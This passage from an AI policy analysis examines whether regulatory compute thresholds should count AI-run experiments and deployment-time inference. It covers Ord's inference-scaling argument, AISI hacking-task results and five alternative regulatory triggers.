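On a narrower reading, the drafters wrote "humans" only because they assumed that humans do the research. The distinction would then be between compute that reaches the model through its data or parameters and compute that only produces knowledge about how to train. Experiments would be excluded whoever ran them. Otherwise, if two developers ran identical experiments and trained identical models, only the one whose AI system read the results would have to count the experiments.

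The literal reading also causes a problem when models share research. An improved training method can help every later model, and the guidelines don't divide shared compute among them. Each new model's total might have to include the compute from every AI-run experiment its developer had ever used, so the totals would keep growing even if the final training runs stayed the same size.

But the narrower reading would exclude more and more of the work behind new models if AI systems took over research. It also doesn't explain why the guidelines specify humans. Developers have used automated architecture searches for years. Nobody needs to learn anything from the designs these searches reject, and running those designs seems similar to generating 100 samples to select 10.

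A reasonable compromise would be to count automated experiments that a developer runs to produce a particular model, and to exclude general research, whether people or AI systems do it. That would need a change to the guidelines, which say that the list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on the automation of AI research in November 2026. In the meantime, a developer close to the threshold could log AI-run experiments separately and calculate its total with and without them.

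A threshold based on spending would avoid the question of who learned from an experiment. *The Frontier Act*, a proposed federal law from the office of Rep. Trahan, includes a measure of spending on development, training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. This measure would count experiments whether a person or an AI system ran them. But it would also count safety tests, which the EU leaves out, so a developer could move closer to the threshold by testing its model more thoroughly.

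## Deciding whether deployment compute should count

Current laws compare training compute with a threshold and leave out the compute that developers use to serve a finished model. There are two main reasons to count it. More computation per answer can make a model more capable, so models trained with equal compute can differ in capability. Deployment compute also limits how many copies of a model can run at once.

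The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has measured how using more compute per task affects models' performance on hacking tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimates the longest task, measured by how long it would take a human, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased that length from about 2 hours to about 14, with no further training.

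### Three amounts of deployment compute

"Deployment compute" can mean any of three amounts, which matter for different reasons:

| Amount | What it affects | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per task | How hard a task the model can complete | Dangerous capabilities |
| Compute per user | How many hard tasks one person or group can attempt | Misuse |
| Total fleet compute | How many copies can work at once | Speed and scale of the effects on society |

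The invented model from the previous section has 100 billion parameters and took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Each token takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so a task of 50 million tokens takes 10^19 FLOP, or 1/600,000 of the training compute. A user who runs 1,000 such tasks uses 10^22 FLOP. Reusing cached results would reduce both figures.

Suppose the developer then serves the model on the 8,000 chips that trained it, at a tenth of their peak speed. The chips process about 340 billion tokens a day, enough for 137,000 tasks at 2.5 million tokens each but only 6,800 at 50 million. More generally, if each task needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can work on only 1% as many tasks (Ord 2025, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*). A developer that relies on inference for capability can therefore deploy fewer copies on release day, which reduces the immediate effect on society.

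This offers little reassurance about misuse. Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a revised version of the essay, that someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon may need high performance on only a few tasks. Such a person can use a lot of compute on each one.

### Ord's argument against training thresholds

Ord starts from research on the trade-off between training and inference. It suggests that ten times as much inference on a task often improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times as much training. As a rule of thumb, counting in orders of magnitude (factors of ten),

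$$\text{effective orders} = \text{orders of pretraining compute} + 0.7 \times \text{orders of extra inference}$$

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. Its training compute would still be below both the EU's threshold of 10^25 and the American one of 10^26. That much inference would be too expensive to provide to every user, but affordable for a few important tasks.

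The argument only works if the model can make good use of 10,000 times as much compute. Ord acknowledged that many techniques reach a plateau, and that a model like GPT-4, which wasn't trained for long reasoning, might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. But he expected developers to delay the plateau, and pointed out that OpenAI's o3 had already used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. The first version described inference scaling as "breaking" thresholds, but the more cautious revised version says it may "complicate" them.

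Training a model to reason seems to let it use extra compute at deployment. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 with the model it was probably built from. On a mathematics test, reasoning training added 6 percentage points at the same answer length. It also taught the model to reason for up to 30 times as long, which added another 28 points. Across three tests, longer reasoning accounted for 63% to 92% of the gain. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and Anthropic hasn't confirmed that Sonnet 3.7 was built from the other.

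### Whether the gains level off

According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), larger token budgets rarely changed the results of hacking tests until late 2025 because many models quickly reached the plateaus Ord mentioned. Models released since November 2025 could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens, and their success rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. At the limit of 50 million tokens, an average attempt cost around $10.

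Other fields vary a great deal. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the budgets on five public tests above their usual levels and averaged the gains over six models:

| Test | Tokens per attempt | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
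| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores plateaued most clearly on HealthBench, where using over 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The small gains on the two software tests are weaker evidence of a plateau because their budgets didn't double. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the highest budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the newer ones, though that result is based on only 12 problems.

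The scoring was generous, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its submitted answers was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model got feedback on whether each answer was correct, but only 9 when it didn't. A hacker gets this kind of feedback automatically, because a break-in either works or fails, but someone with a medical question usually doesn't.

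Several studies of AI agents have found limits to the gains from extra compute in deployment. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), longer runs usually helped at first, but then accuracy levelled off or fell. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) found that extra tokens helped agents refine the strategy they started with, but not find a better one when a hard task required it. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that agents kept improving across the whole range of token budgets it measured, but with diminishing returns at larger budgets. Past a certain point, using tokens to start separate attempts worked better than extending one.

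More inference has also not made better models unnecessary. AISI tested seven models on simulated networks, including a corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no plateau. But at a fixed 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network rose from 1.7 with a model from August 2024 to 9.8 with one from February 2026. Eighteen months of development therefore helped far more than ten times the inference. (Some of that came from better methods rather than more training compute.)

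Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested Ord's argument on public benchmark results. Models with more training compute generally scored higher at any given inference budget. In every release period, scores levelled off as models used more tokens, although newer models could usually use more before this happened. On one science test, models with about 10^24 FLOP of training needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70%, while models with about 10^25 needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders.

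Either exchange rate fits Ord's example quite well. Matching 1,000 times as much training would take about 3,000 times as much inference at 1.2 orders of magnitude and 16,000 times at 1.4. The disagreement is about whether any model can use that much inference before its performance plateaus.

The exchange rate between training and inference compute also varies by task. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was trained with nine times as much compute as the smaller gpt-oss-20b. On a scientific coding test, the larger model gained five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens, so extra inference widened its lead. On a different test, the smaller model gained more.

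Some of the rise in compute per task comes from models doing longer tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) argues that inference scaling should mean using more compute relative to what a human would cost for the same work. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 didn't depend on inference scaling in this sense, but the paper's charts use invented data. The distinction matters for forecasting whether AI will stay affordable, but less for safety, because an attack that would take an expert 14 hours is dangerous if a model can do it for $10, whether or not that ability came from inference scaling.

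The plateaus that Ord acknowledged still limit older models and some tasks without clear feedback, but most recent models keep improving on hacking tasks up to the largest token budgets tested. By Ord's rule, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is equivalent to multiplying training compute by about eight. That could matter a lot for a model just under a threshold, but it is much less than the thousandfold jump in Ord's example, which nobody has demonstrated.

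### Why amortization doesn't belong in a hazard trigger

A product footprint divides training among units of use to share responsibility for it. The same division would defeat the purpose of a law meant to identify dangerous models. Suppose two identical models each took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, but one has a million users and the other a billion. Training compute per user would be 2 × 10^19 FLOP for the first and 2 × 10^16 for the second. The more widely used model would look a thousand times smaller, although it has the same abilities and more people could misuse it.

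A developer could then escape the law by giving its model away. Before release, when safety duties are most useful, there would also be no users to divide by.

Dividing a model's training compute among its fine-tunes would cause the same problem. If 1,000 companies fine-tuned one of these models and each counted an equal share of its training compute, each share would be 2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is below even the EU's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, though every fine-tune would start with all of the base model's abilities.

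### What regulators could do about inference

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys three sets of rules: the EU AI Act, a revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice. All three attach duties to training compute, and none to inference. Its table omits California and New York, whose thresholds also cover only training.

Ansari then rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference:

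| Readiness | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| In commercial use | 15 | Counting tokens, identifying customers, limiting request rates, suspending access |
| Two to three years away | 2 | Proof that a request ran in a secure part of a chip |
| Needs research | 2 | Cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring energy per request |

"In commercial use" means only that at least one large provider runs the underlying technology, often for billing or to prevent abuse, and doesn't necessarily mean a regulator could rely on the results. Ansari judged 13 of the 20 measures adequate against evasion by a user with few resources, but none adequate against a state running models on its own hardware. Anyone who runs an open model on a private computer also avoids most of the measures.

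The ratings are one researcher's judgments. A second person checked seven of them and agreed on five. The rating for energy seems too pessimistic, since Ansari says the meters already exist and providers choose not to share the readings. Google has published a figure for energy per prompt.

Ansari also calls the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". That is fair if it means that training compute isn't the only factor. But Ruiloba Portilla's results suggest that it is an important one, and Ansari would still keep training thresholds as a first screen.

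### Five possible triggers

| Trigger | What someone must measure | Catches wrongly | Misses | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold, then capability tests | Training FLOP, then scores at several token budgets | Few models, since harmless ones can be cleared | Capable models below the threshold | Very low |
| Lower threshold for reasoning models | Training FLOP and type of post-training | Many ordinary reasoning models | Small models, and reasoning training added by others | Very low |
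| Training plus deployment total | Training FLOP and inference on every copy | Popular, harmless models | A few very demanding tasks | Low for one provider's totals, high for open models |
| Duties on cloud providers | Each customer's identity and use | Heavy business users | Private hardware and split accounts | High |
| Developer's total spending | Audited accounts | Large firms without dangerous models | Small firms that build on others' models | Very low for users |

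**Capability tests after a training threshold.** The threshold limits how many models need testing, and the tests measure capability, which is what lawmakers care about. But the results depend on how many tokens the model is allowed to use. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could change a risk assessment. Testers should therefore raise the token budget until the results stop improving, or report that they were still improving when the test ended.

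This is affordable for hacking tests. Running 71 tasks five times each would cost about $3,550 at AISI's average of $10 per attempt, although longer simulated attacks cost more. The tests use the evaluator's own prompts, so nobody has to read users' conversations.

**A lower threshold for reasoning models.** Ord suggests covering all models above 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, and also models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if post-training has taught them to use a lot of inference. Ruiloba Portilla uses estimates of 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP for gpt-oss-120b and 5.5 × 10^23 for gpt-oss-20b. Both are reasoning models, but by these estimates a 10^24 threshold would cover only gpt-oss-120b.

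The rule needs a definition of reasoning training that developers can't easily get around, and Ord accepts that the rule would be less clear-cut than a single number. It would also have to account for companies that add reasoning training to someone else's open model. Such training can take little compute, so these companies might never reach the EU's one-third threshold for modified models.

**A combined total** of training and deployment compute measures the wrong thing, because it rises with how much a model is used, regardless of how dangerous the use is. The invented model would pass 10^25 FLOP after serving 20 trillion tokens. With ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic, at 500 tokens per message, that would take 16 days, even if every message were as harmless as a request for a recipe. If someone instead ran the model privately for 1,000 hacking attempts at 50 million tokens each, the total would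 rise by less than 0.2%.

Ord objects that current thresholds regulate dangerous objects, while a combined total would regulate their use. One company could then legally run a model without extra safeguards while another would need them for the same model. For an open model, somebody would also have to collect usage data from every computer that runs it.

A rule could instead use the largest amount of inference per task and convert it to equivalent training compute with a formula like Ord's. That would at least measure something related to capability. But the exchange rate between inference and training compute varies by task, and a user can often extend a task by asking the model to continue.

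**Duties on cloud providers.** Cloud companies already know who their customers are and how much compute each one uses. Ansari compares a duty to keep such records with the rules that make banks check customers and report suspicious payments. Ansari considers the 20 measures in four settings. Cloud platforms and marketplaces could make the most use of them, with ten as main tools, compared with seven for a national regulator.

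Dangerous use is hard to tell from ordinary use by quantity. A thousand hacking attempts of 50 million tokens each would use 50 billion tokens and cost about $10,000. The example company from earlier sections spends $100,000 a year on AI and uses 17.6 billion tokens in that time. The attacker would use nearly three times as many tokens but spend a tenth as much, so a spending limit would flag the ordinary company first.

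An attacker could also split the work among several accounts or providers. This may reduce performance only a little, since *When Agents Slow Down* found that separate attempts eventually work better than one long attempt.

To tell attackers from programmers, the provider would have to look at what customers ask. Ansari says that this monitoring is legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and that it's unclear whether existing privacy laws allow it. Identity checks and usage totals alone would be less intrusive, but would help more with investigating an attack than preventing one.

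The proposed Frontier Act would measure **a developer's total spending**, including inference used in experiments but excluding the cost of serving users. Accountants can check this figure without seeing any user's data. But it describes the company rather than the model. A large firm could exceed the threshold with many harmless products, and a small one could stay below it by adapting a powerful open model.

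A fixed amount of money also buys more capability every year. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests fell by a median factor of 73 a year, though the estimates vary enormously. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the spending threshold to cover the same capabilities.

### The defence of training-only thresholds

Defenders of the current approach reply that a developer knows a model's training compute before release but not how people will use it. The developer of the hypothetical model can't know whether users will send one trillion tokens or a hundred trillion, or whether any user will attempt an attack. A duty that depended on use might begin only after the harm it was meant to prevent, and if the developer had published the parameters, it couldn't withdraw them.

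*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) gives further reasons why training compute suited regulators. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so regulators can find them. Only a few large companies do them, and the burden of regulation falls on those companies rather than on users. Caputo expects these advantages to weaken as more capability comes from other sources, and recommends that regulators also monitor inputs such as data and inference compute.

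The defenders' reply is convincing against a combined total but much weaker against capability tests, because developers can measure how much a model improves with more tokens before release, without knowing how people will use it. By then they also know whether they trained it to reason.

Testing before release can still miss improvements that come later, such as better software for running agents or cheaper inference that makes longer attempts affordable. A regulator could require new tests while the model is in service and order safeguards if the results get worse. For an open model, though, the regulator could only use new tests to warn people about copies already in circulation.
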